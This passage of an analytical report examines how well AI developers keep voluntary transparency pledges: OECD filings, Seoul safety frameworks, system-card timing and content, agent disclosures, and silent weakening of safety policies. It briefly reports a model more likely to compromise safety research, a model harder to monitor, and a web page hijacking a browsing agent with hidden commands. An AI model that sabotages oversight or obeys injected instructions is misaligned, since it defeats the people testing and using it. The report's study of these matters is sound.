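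Organisations that hadn't pledged could file too. The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* named 19 organisations in the first batch of reports, and 25 had filed by the end of 2025. They included a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies alongside the large AI developers.

The second round began on 28 May 2026 with a shorter, revised form. By 30 November the OECD had published 35 new reports, 40% more than in the first round, but only 16 of the 25 first-round reporters (64%) had filed again. The other 19 reports came from newcomers, including the Paris transport operator RATP and Malt, a marketplace for freelancers. Cohere was the only newcomer that had also signed at Seoul.

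Most of the large developers that filed in 2025 filed again, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ten of the thirteen original pledgers had filed a second report, all but Amazon and the Japanese companies Preferred Networks and SoftBank. If a report counts as current for a year, Amazon's was only a month out of date, and the other two were more than seven months out of date.

Even the companies that filed twice left a long gap between reports. Anthropic's and OpenAI's first reports date from 15 April 2025, and their second ones appeared more than 17 months later, on 2 October 2026. The OECD was partly responsible, because it didn't open its revised form until late May. It also gave 31 of the 35 new reports the same October publication date, although it assigns many of them, including Anthropic's, to the second quarter.

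The second round also came with new pledges. The OECD (2026) named 56 organisations that had promised to use the revised form, and encouraged them to submit by 1 September. Six months after the launch, 21 of the 56 (38%) had a published report. In the first group, twelve of the thirteen companies had published one within six months. The rate fell sharply, but the second group includes dozens of small French firms that weren't in the first. Of the eleven companies in both groups, ten filed within six months the first time and eight the second time. That is a much smaller decline, and with so few companies it may not mean anything.

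Mistral AI, one of the 56, had not filed by the end of November. Meta, xAI, Nvidia and IBM have never filed, but they aren't on either list of pledges, so they haven't broken a promise to file. The Chinese developers may not have broken one either, because the OECD restricts the questionnaire to organisations based in certain jurisdictions.

### Documents that leave out what the company promised

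Counting documents treats all those with the right title equally, whatever they contain. METR compared the contents of the twelve frameworks in December 2025, and its results can be used to recount the Seoul signatories by what they wrote.

All but three of the twelve frameworks (Naver's, Cohere's and Nvidia's) had capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and eight for halting its development. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft were the only six companies whose frameworks had all three. Counting only those six lowers the filing rate from 60% to 30% of the twenty signatories.

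The lower figure rests on a somewhat harsh standard. Under the Seoul text, as copied in AGORA, companies can define thresholds by estimates of risk or by the setting in which they release a model, so a framework without capability thresholds could still comply. A framework that doesn't specify when the company would stop is harder to excuse, because the signatories promised to set out what they would do if a model exceeded a threshold.

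Cohere's framework also makes the treatment of Samsung seem harder to justify. METR counts Cohere's document as a safety framework, but the risks it covers include malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. These are serious harms, though mostly not the catastrophic ones that other companies' frameworks address. Anyone who reads "severe risks" generously enough to accept Cohere's document needs a reason to reject Samsung's.

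Some documents also contain escape clauses. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The framework counts as one filing, the same as a framework with no such condition.

Most frameworks also score badly against a detailed standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. They also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether the company had kept them.

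The Hiroshima reports have similar problems. According to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks, reviewers of the first round found the answers high-level, inconsistent in scope and hard to compare or verify. The revised form is better, but a company could file a report on its risk management without naming any risk it faces.

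## Whether model safety reports arrive on time and what they leave out

A system card should accompany every significant new model, so the cards give outsiders many more chances to see whether a company's habits are changing than its first safety framework, which it publishes only once. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI each released an important model three to six weeks before publishing its card. By the end of the year, all three had also published a card on the day a model launched. The contents have improved less clearly, since the cards are much longer but outsiders still can't check most of the results.

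### Release dates and report dates

The table shows twelve prominent releases. The lag starts on the first day the public could use the model, even as a preview or a paid extra.

| Model | Company | Public release | System card | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep research | OpenAI | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
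| Llama 4 | Meta | 5 April 2025 | by 9 April 2025 | at most 4 days |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 14 April 2025 | none | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | xAI | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
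| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 28 May 2026 | 28 May 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | October 2026 | by 2 October 2026 | at most 1 day |

The list of twelve models deliberately includes the four most disputed releases of 2025, so it exaggerates how often cards are late. The share counted as late also depends heavily on the deadline chosen. Only six to eight models had a card on release day, but ten had one within 30 days and eleven within 90.

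A lag of a few weeks can matter because models don't stay current for long. Anthropic followed Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 after 42 days, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki page *Anthropic's large language models*. Grok 4 went without a model card for the same length of time.

### The four disputed releases of 2025

OpenAI launched deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes long reports, on 2 February, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption* (2025). The agent ran on an early version of o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released separately, and it had no system card. *We're in Deep Research*, a commentary on the launch, calls this "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments.

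OpenAI wrote in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published 23 days after the product's launch, that it had tested the system for safety before launching it. If so, only the report was late. Willison (2025), a software developer who keeps a public log of AI news, recorded that the card appeared on the day OpenAI extended access from subscribers paying $200 a month to those paying $20, so it was on time for that wider launch.

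Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the longest argument. Google released it as an experimental model in March 2025, while advertising that it led common benchmarks. On 2 April a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the company had tested the model before release and that documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025). Two weeks later Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which an AI governance expert called "meager" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). A longer report appeared in late June.

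That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google replied that it was keeping them. Calling the model experimental is a weak defence, because the White House commitment covers significant public releases and has no exception for previews. Google's better argument is that none of the commitments it signed set a deadline.

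OpenAI never published a system card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said that the model "is not a frontier model", as quoted in *Lacking AI Safety Net, Some Powerful Models Come With Trust Issues*. OpenAI probably owed no report under either wording of the White House commitment, because its reasoning models outperformed GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, so GPT-4.1 was arguably neither the industry's best model nor the company's own. But OpenAI did depart from its usual practice, since a news report that AllSides (2025) excerpted said a system card "typically accompanies" the company's releases.

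xAI took longest. It released Grok 4 on 9 July without a card, and Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said publicly that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The results did not appear until 20 August, the same day as the final version of xAI's safety framework. xAI never signed the White House commitments, but it did sign at Seoul, where companies promised to report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short. Hendrycks's statement answers the charge that xAI skipped the tests. It doesn't explain why readers had to wait six weeks for the results.

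None of these four cases is a clear breach, since the promises have no deadlines and let the companies interpret their scope. Google's and xAI's delays are the hardest to excuse, because each company was promoting the model as its best.

### Whether the companies got faster

The delay between a model's release and its safety report shrank during 2025. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) on the day it launched the product. Google and xAI also published cards on launch day for their main November releases.

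Punctuality in 2026 is harder to judge because all the dated releases from that year in the table are Anthropic's, and Anthropic was already punctual. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 both have the model's release date on the cover. The wiki page lists a card for each of the fifteen models that Anthropic released from February 2025 to June 2026, including the small, cheap ones. Haiku 5.5 was released in October, and by the 2nd of that month Anthropic (2026) had already covered its card on the Transparency Hub, a site that summarises the company's safety reports.

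Some evidence also suggests that OpenAI now reports on models it would have skipped in 2025. Its list of safety publications, *Deployment safety*, includes an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra. Terra was OpenAI's name for the lower-cost option in its previous family of models, so GPT-6.1 Terra is roughly the kind of model for which the company declined to write a card in April 2025. OpenAI also published *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, a safety report on changes to models already in use.

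There is no sign that publication delays grew again at Anthropic or OpenAI, but this evidence can't establish that Google, Meta and xAI stayed punctual. California and the European Union now have disclosure rules, and critics have already accused companies of breaking California's. A company that publishes a report on launch day in 2026 may therefore be keeping a voluntary commitment or obeying the law, and readers can't tell which from the publication date alone.

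### Previews, internal use and the start of the clock

Google and its critics disagreed partly about when a model counts as released. In its April 2025 model card, Google promised a detailed technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was "generally available". The card came out three weeks after the first public preview but before general availability, so whether it was late depends on which of the two counts as the release.

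OpenAI avoided this problem with GPT-5.6 in 2026. It published a card for the preview and promised in it to provide an updated version at general availability. The later card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6*, includes a log of the changes. Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, publishing a card even though only invited organisations could use the model. That card ran to more than 200 pages, according to Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026).

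The British lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition would settle most arguments about previews, but it doesn't cover a company's own use of a model before release. Anthropic's June card, *Claude Fable 5* (2026), mentions "extensive internal use" of Mythos 5 before release. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Staff could therefore rely on the model for some time before outsiders could read about its risks.

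A company that uses a model internally before publishing a safety report breaks no promise, because the White House reporting commitment covers only public releases. But some risks exist before release. A thief can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a model that behaves badly can do damage inside the company that built it. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use "rather than after". Companies rarely announce when internal use begins, so outsiders usually can't calculate how long after that date a report appears.

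The end point for measuring a delay is also unclear, because a model can change after its card comes out. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine AI providers disclose about such changes. In one example, DeepSeek kept the model name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months through ten documented releases, so a developer who used that name throughout would have used a series of different models.

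Not every change to a model needs a new safety report. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company changed the instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality to make it more conversational. A log entry is probably enough for that. Abraham and Bucknall propose different requirements for different types of change. A new dangerous ability would require a full re-evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety filter would require a public log entry. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and a company could tune its model to stay just under any fixed threshold.

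### Reports promised at regular intervals

Even when safety reports are published on a schedule rather than with a model release, lateness is often hard to measure because the companies' promises are too vague.

Anthropic's Risk Reports come closest to a regular schedule. They assess the danger from all of the company's models together, while a system card covers what one new model changes. When Anthropic introduced them in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it said it would publish one every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026 and the next full report in August. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi) also lists an update to the first report on 26 May. The six months between full reports is the longest gap Anthropic's commitment allows. If the May update counts, the company was well within that limit.

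Under the policy's second trigger, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis of any new model that is "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has publicly analysed. Mythos 5 was the most capable model Anthropic had trained, and the June card includes such an analysis. But Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had skipped a required analysis.

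In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made the company less certain. Reports whose conclusions can become less favorable to the company are better evidence of a working process than reports that repeat the same conclusion each time. METR has since reviewed part of the August report.

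Google made a vaguer promise in its April 2025 card, saying it would publish additional reports on dangerous-capability tests at "regular cadences", with one "coming soon". It did publish more. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, a 45-page paper, was available by July, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, cites a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under Google DeepMind's safety framework. But Google never specified the interval between reports, so nobody can tell whether one is overdue.

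OpenAI's Safety Evaluations Hub has the same weakness. OpenAI launched the hub, a web page of test results, in May 2025, shortly after the argument over GPT-4.1, and said it would publish internal evaluations more frequently, according to Briefly's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. "More frequently" doesn't set a number of updates, so outsiders can't calculate what share arrived on time. Two updates a year would meet the commitment if the company had previously published one. A web page also has to be checked more often than a dated PDF, because the company can replace old results with new ones, and later readers can't see the trend unless someone saved a copy.

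### What system cards disclose

Model cards have become much longer. Workroom Productions counted six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5, compared with 200 or more for Mythos Preview less than two years later. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from six pages to 17 within a few months. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that eight of those 17 pages covered severe risks, but outside evaluations took up only half a page. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published a model card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

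Checking whether a safety report explains how the company ran its tests and what the scores mean is a better way to judge disclosure than measuring the report's length. OpenAI did fairly well on this with GPT-5. In its November 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI had described several biology tests, including one by an outside organisation, SecureBio. The company also explained how it had prompted the model to get its best performance and gave scores for human experts. Without the experts' scores, readers couldn't tell whether a score of, say, 60% on a virology test was alarming or reassuring.

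Abraham and Bucknall found that seven of the nine providers they studied published numerical safety results, and six compared them with results from earlier versions of the model. But no provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 card refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers use dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that customers can also use, and even its cards sometimes report the highest score from several internal versions. One researcher scored all the providers, though a co-author audited the evidence afterwards.

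Companies could fix at least part of this. Replicate, a service that runs other developers' models, gives each version an identifier computed from its contents, so a user can confirm that nothing has changed. Closed models are harder to check, since filters and hidden instructions also affect their behaviour, but a company could name the tested version in the card with almost no effort.

Many outsiders can't rerun the tests, because companies often use private tests, special software or far more computing power than a customer can buy. Six of the nine providers in the study also had terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way. Cohere, which explicitly banned benchmarking, had the study's highest percentage score for transparency. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes an interface that shows independent results, where they exist, next to the developer's own,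 including how far the scores diverge.

### Bad news in the small print

A company can publish an unfavourable result and still make it hard to find. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, the card includes a British government test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its own behaviour. Simula's researchers complained that Anthropic had put this and other regressions beneath a reassuring headline.

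Simula's complaint is partly fair. Anthropic's executive summary describes the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 and doesn't mention the sevenfold increase. It also highlights the best result yet on one outside test of prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model), while Simula found that the model and its safeguards had become worse at blocking such attacks. These findings can both be true, because different tests measure different attacks, but the summary includes only the favourable one. Simula's criticism on self-harm goes too far, since the summary mentions "some regressions" in how the model responded.

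Other companies have sometimes been more direct. OpenAI listed among the main points in the introduction to its GPT-6 Astra card that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI used its Grok 4.1 card to correct an error in its earlier reporting. Both companies deserve credit for these disclosures, but readers see only the bad results that a company chose to publish, so they can't tell what share it left out.

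Readers can partly check for omissions by looking for tests that a company reported for its last model but not for the next. A company can reasonably drop a test once every new model scores near the top, but that explanation doesn't work if its previous model scored far below that. Simula found this kind of omission at Anthropic, which had stopped disclosing certain details about contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data and inflate its scores. Anthropic still disclosed more about contamination than OpenAI or Google did, so a ranking of the three companies would miss the decline in its reporting.

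Earlier disclosures also left out important information. A year after the White House commitments, Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital-rights group, complained that outsiders didn't know the results of the companies' red-teaming or even what they were testing for, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Today's safety reports from the largest developers are a clear improvement, even those where bad results are hard to find.

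### The gap between models and agents

Companies disclose much less once they turn a model into a product that acts on its own. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, systems that can do things like browse websites, send emails or edit files with little supervision. They collected 45 pieces of information on each agent from public sources up to the end of 2025, then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes.

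The 2025 AI Agent Index found no internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Eight of the 45 items recorded for each agent concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries (56%) were blank. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one each.

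According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 agents operated at "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of them had any published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Perplexity's Comet, a web browser that carries out tasks with almost no chance for the user to step in, had none. In 2025 security researchers found that a malicious web page could make Comet follow hidden commands.

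The index's numbers are weaker evidence of broken promises than they seem. Staufer and colleagues recorded only information about the agent, not about the model inside it, so a product built on GPT-5 gets no credit for OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. This is defensible because an agent's tools and permissions create risks that the model doesn't pose when it only answers questions. But the White House and Seoul reporting promises are mostly about models, so a company can release a new agent on an old model without having promised to report on it. Many of the companies that make the agents also signed neither commitment.

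A blank entry in the index means only that the researchers found no public information, and only four companies sent substantive comments on their entries. The index can't yet show whether disclosure has declined, because the researchers changed both the selection rules and the questions after the first edition in 2024, so the two editions' figures aren't comparable.

### When a company has a good reason to withhold

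The White House and Seoul commitments both let companies withhold sensitive details. According to Nolan and Kahn, the Seoul signatories agreed to share those details with their home governments instead.

Some of the evidence left out of safety reports should stay private. The questions in a bioweapons test could teach a reader something dangerous, and once they are online, future models may train on them and score well without having the ability being tested. A precise description of a safety filter would help people get around it. Samadi (2026) observes in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that system cards have become a public account of a model's safety even where they lack the evidence that matters most for decisions.

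But a security reason usually covers a particular detail, not the whole subject. It is often possible to publish something useful without the dangerous part:

| What is missing | Is there a security reason? | What the company could still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from a bioweapons test | Yes, a strong one | The type of test, the score and how experts did |
| How a misuse filter works | Yes, a strong one | How often testers got past it |
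| A security flaw not yet fixed | Yes, until the company fixes it | That a flaw exists, with details later |
| Whether an outside body tested the model | Rarely | The tester's name and the dates |
| Which version the company tested | Almost never | The version's identifier |
| A worse score than the previous model's | Rarely | The score |

Selective disclosure is more likely when the missing item is near the bottom of this table. In April 2025, for example, Google would not tell *Fortune* whether the British government's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it had promised at Seoul to explain how outsiders take part in its assessments. In August, after the lawmakers' letter, a spokesperson confirmed that the institute had tested it. It is hard to think of a security risk that would have justified keeping this secret in April but not in August. If a confidentiality agreement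 prevented Google from answering, it could have said so.

It also matters whether a company admits that something is missing. Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report in redacted form, and its card for Claude Fable 5.1 links to a file with "Redacted" in its name. Readers of the report therefore know that a fuller version exists and can ask whether anyone independent has read it. When a card has no section on AI research ability, outsiders can't tell whether the company withheld the results, found nothing or never ran the test. The Future of Life Institute criticised xAI in 2026 for this gap. xAI could close most of it by stating in one sentence whether it had run such tests, which would not help an attacker.

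## How safety policies change from one version to the next

Readers have to judge a system card against the safety framework that applied when the company released the model, and seven of the twelve companies with a framework have revised theirs at least once. Zhu's September 2026 study found that when companies changed an existing commitment, they usually weakened it, and that they left most of the specific changes out of their own accounts of the revisions. The study is careful, but these findings depend on debatable judgements about what counts as a change and what counts as announcing it.

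### How Zhu traced the changes

Zhu first collected the public versions of all twelve companies' frameworks, 43 files in total. Each file has a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so anyone can check that a copy is identical. Nine files had replaced earlier ones under the same version label. Most of these replacements only fixed things like spelling.

The seven companies' revisions produced nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of these pairs in full for the main results. For five others, Anthropic had published a redline, a copy with every edit marked, so none of those changes counted as silent.

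For each pair of policy versions, Zhu listed the commitments in the older version, looked for each one's counterpart in the newer version, and then searched the newer version for commitments with no predecessor. Any statement that the company does, will do, aims to do or may do something counts as a commitment. This produced 710 commitment instances, with a promise counted again each time the company revises its policy.

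Zhu then classified each instance as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. "Relocated" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or as a non-binding recommendation. A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the company discloses or what happens as a result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force is not. If a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened.

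The next step was to compare each change with what the company had told readers, for example in a changelog or an announcement. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but doesn't give the direction or substance of the change, and silent otherwise.

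Microsoft only partly announced one change to its framework. The company had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but the framework now requires this at least every twelve months. The changelog described the change as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", so readers could tell that the timing had changed, but not that Microsoft had halved the minimum frequency.

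Zhu calculates the silent revision rate in two ways:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

### A worked example: Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Zhu found that, of the 69 commitments in the old version, 56 had been weakened, removed or relocated, four had been strengthened and nine were materially unchanged. The new version also added 26 commitments, bringing the number of material changes to 86. Anthropic announced 28 of these changes, partially announced 31 and did not announce 27. The rate of unannounced changes is therefore 67% (58/86) on the strict measure, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, and 31% (27/86) on the lenient measure, which does not.

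Companies announced the best-known changes. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic (2025) promised to pause training a sufficiently capable model until its security met the required standard, and to delete a model's weights if no milder measure would secure them. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained at length why it was giving up commitments of this kind.

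The old policy also required a full round of testing once a model's effective compute had increased fourfold since the last round, or once six months of smaller improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms. Version 3.0 instead schedules a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic announced the new schedule but not the removal of the fourfold trigger, so Zhu classes this change as partially announced.

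Anthropic left some changes out of its account of the new policy. One was that it dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The only ability on the list in version 2.2 was cyber operations. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund also noticed that the new policy no longer mentioned cyber operations and did not explain why. Anthropic also did not mention that it had moved its plans for security audits into a separate compliance document, in vaguer terms.

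Zhu counted more than 14,000 words but only three separate items in Anthropic's account of the changes in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The policy's own changelog has two sentences about the update. One calls it a "comprehensive rewrite" and the other links to the announcement. Yet in the same document, Anthropic promised to record the differences from the previous version in the changelog. Anthropic's list of versions links to redlines for 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0.

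A redline of a complete rewrite would have been hard to read, which was some reason to leave it out, but a list of what happened to 69 commitments would have fit on a few pages.

Zhu also tested what a redline adds by tracing Anthropic's next, much smaller revision. The redline marked all five material changes. Someone who read only the written summaries would have missed one of them and learned of another without its direction. The direction of those two changes was also unclear from the redline, because it marks edits without explaining them.

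### What changed across all the revisions

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict silent rate | Lenient silent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (October 2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (April 2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (September 2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version (February 2026) | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
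| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (February 2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 (April 2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (April 2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 (July 2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions (February 2025 to June 2026) | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

Companies published an account of what changed for eight revisions, which contain 392 material changes. They announced 140 of these changes, partially announced 134 and made 118 silently. The share of unannounced changes is 64% (252/392) under the strict rate, which includes partially announced changes, and 30% under the lenient rate, which does not. Zhu could not calculate a rate for xAI because the company published no account of any of its revisions, so the average leaves out the least transparent company. Treating xAI's 88 changes as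 silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Counting whole sections of the policy instead of single commitments lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. A section counts as announced if the company announced any change in it. These figures are more relevant to someone who only wants to know which parts of a policy to reread.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. (The table's rows add up to 307 because Zhu's tables differ by one for DeepMind's 2025 revision.) The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out, so no single company accounts for it. Excluding the 54 changes that went in both directions lowers the share only to 70%.

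The 75% covers only changes to existing commitments and excludes 173 new ones, so it doesn't mean that three-quarters of all changes weakened the policies. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up only 48% of all material changes. That assumption is probably too generous to the companies, because a new sentence about something the company "may" do also counts as an addition.

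Only three revisions strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened. Meta's 2026 revision did so by a slight margin, and it also added 57 commitments, more than twice as many as any other revision. The second was DeepMind's version 3.1, whose changes DeepMind described in only 358 words, but better than any other company described its own. The third was one of xAI's revisions, which changed just four existing commitments.

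The counts also give every change the same weight, so abandoning a promise to pause training counts as much as dropping an internal list. A company that weakened ten minor commitments but strengthened the most important one could therefore appear to have weakened its policy overall.

### Whether companies keep quieter about weakenings

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were also more often silent in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, though the gap was sometimes very small. In Anthropic's version 3.0, 77% of weakenings and 75% of strengthenings were silent, and there were only four strengthenings.

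This finding is less solid than the overall rates. Much of the difference comes from DeepMind, which fully announced none of the 23 weakenings in its two revisions but announced 11 of 17 strengthenings. Without DeepMind, the gap shrinks to 65% against 59%. On the lenient reading, it nearly disappears even with DeepMind included, at 33% against 30%. Companies seem to mention the general area of weakenings and strengthenings about equally often, but they are less likely to make clear that a commitment has become weaker.

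Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write a changelog may describe the new features they worked on and lose track of other sentences that changed. That would explain why changelogs omit many changes, but not why they omit weakenings more often. Organisations that want to look good to outsiders might well leave out weakenings more often, but so might staff who are simply enthusiastic about what they have added.

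It is also unclear which kind of account works best. Narrative announcements had a strict silent rate of 70% and itemised changelogs 61%, but with only eight revisions this gap could easily be chance. Accounts with more separate items tended to omit less (correlation −0.58). But longer lists often accompany bigger revisions, and the correlation weakens to −0.13 for the number of items per change. Zhu recommends that companies list every material change and its direction. This would almost by definition end unreported changes, but the data provide little evidence on whether a somewhat longer changelog would help.

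### How reliable the coding is

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded all 710 instances, including those from Anthropic's own policy. Zhu then reviewed 244 individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 of them and changing one. No other person coded any of the instances independently, and Zhu had also written the rules and the hypothesis.

Three repeat runs by the same model led Zhu to re-examine 249 disputed instances. The strict rate fell only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced. The lenient rate depends heavily on how specific a changelog must be to count as mentioning a commitment, so the strict rate is safer to quote.

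Two other Claude models then coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and on their direction. Agreement on whether the company had announced a change was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for tentative conclusions. The models' strict rates for the sample were 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the disagreements had little effect on the overall result. But models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with a second person would be.

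Nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for privacy policies or aviation safety manuals, so 64% could be typical of corporate documents. The Midas Project logs unannounced edits to AI policies, but its log doesn't provide a rate either.

### Revisions at Google DeepMind and xAI

Stelling and colleagues, a separate group, reached similar conclusions about two companies using a different method. Their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments such as "we will" scored higher than tentative ones such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

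These scores measure what a company has written down, so a company with good practices but little in writing scores badly. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, which came third. They disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score. Their 34% for Anthropic is for version 2.2, most of which is no longer in the policy, so it doesn't apply to the current version.

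DeepMind and xAI both revised their frameworks while the study was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could score the old and new texts against the same criteria. They found changes that cost DeepMind points in several places:

- The old framework named three councils that could be involved in decisions. The new one refers to the "appropriate governance function".
- DeepMind had said that it would update its safety cases, the written arguments that a model is safe enough, through red-teaming and revised threat models. Now they "may be updated if deemed necessary".
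- It can now take into account how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it.

This revision removed the "2x" figure from DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and also changed the threshold's wording. In the copies that Zhu reproduces, version 2.0 covers a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", while version 3.0 omits "can or". Read literally, the threshold now applies only after someone has used a model to speed up research, rather than as soon as a model is able to do so. DeepMind may not have intended this, but it arguably weakens the policy more than removing the figure does, because the policy is meant to prepare for danger in advance.

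Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February 2025 draft policy with the final version from that August. The draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In the final version, xAI said only that it "may" give outside testers and government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. xAI had also planned to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but the final version says only that it "may" do so. xAI can argue that it never promised these things because the February text was a draft, but publishing that draft also allowed it to say it had met the Seoul deadline.

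xAI's June 2026 revision removed one of the few numerical limits in any framework. The company had set a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie, as its criterion for releasing a model. It replaced this with a general test of whether risks are "acceptable". A model that lies almost half the time would have passed the old limit, so it was hardly strict, but an outsider could have checked it.

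### Revisions at OpenAI and Meta

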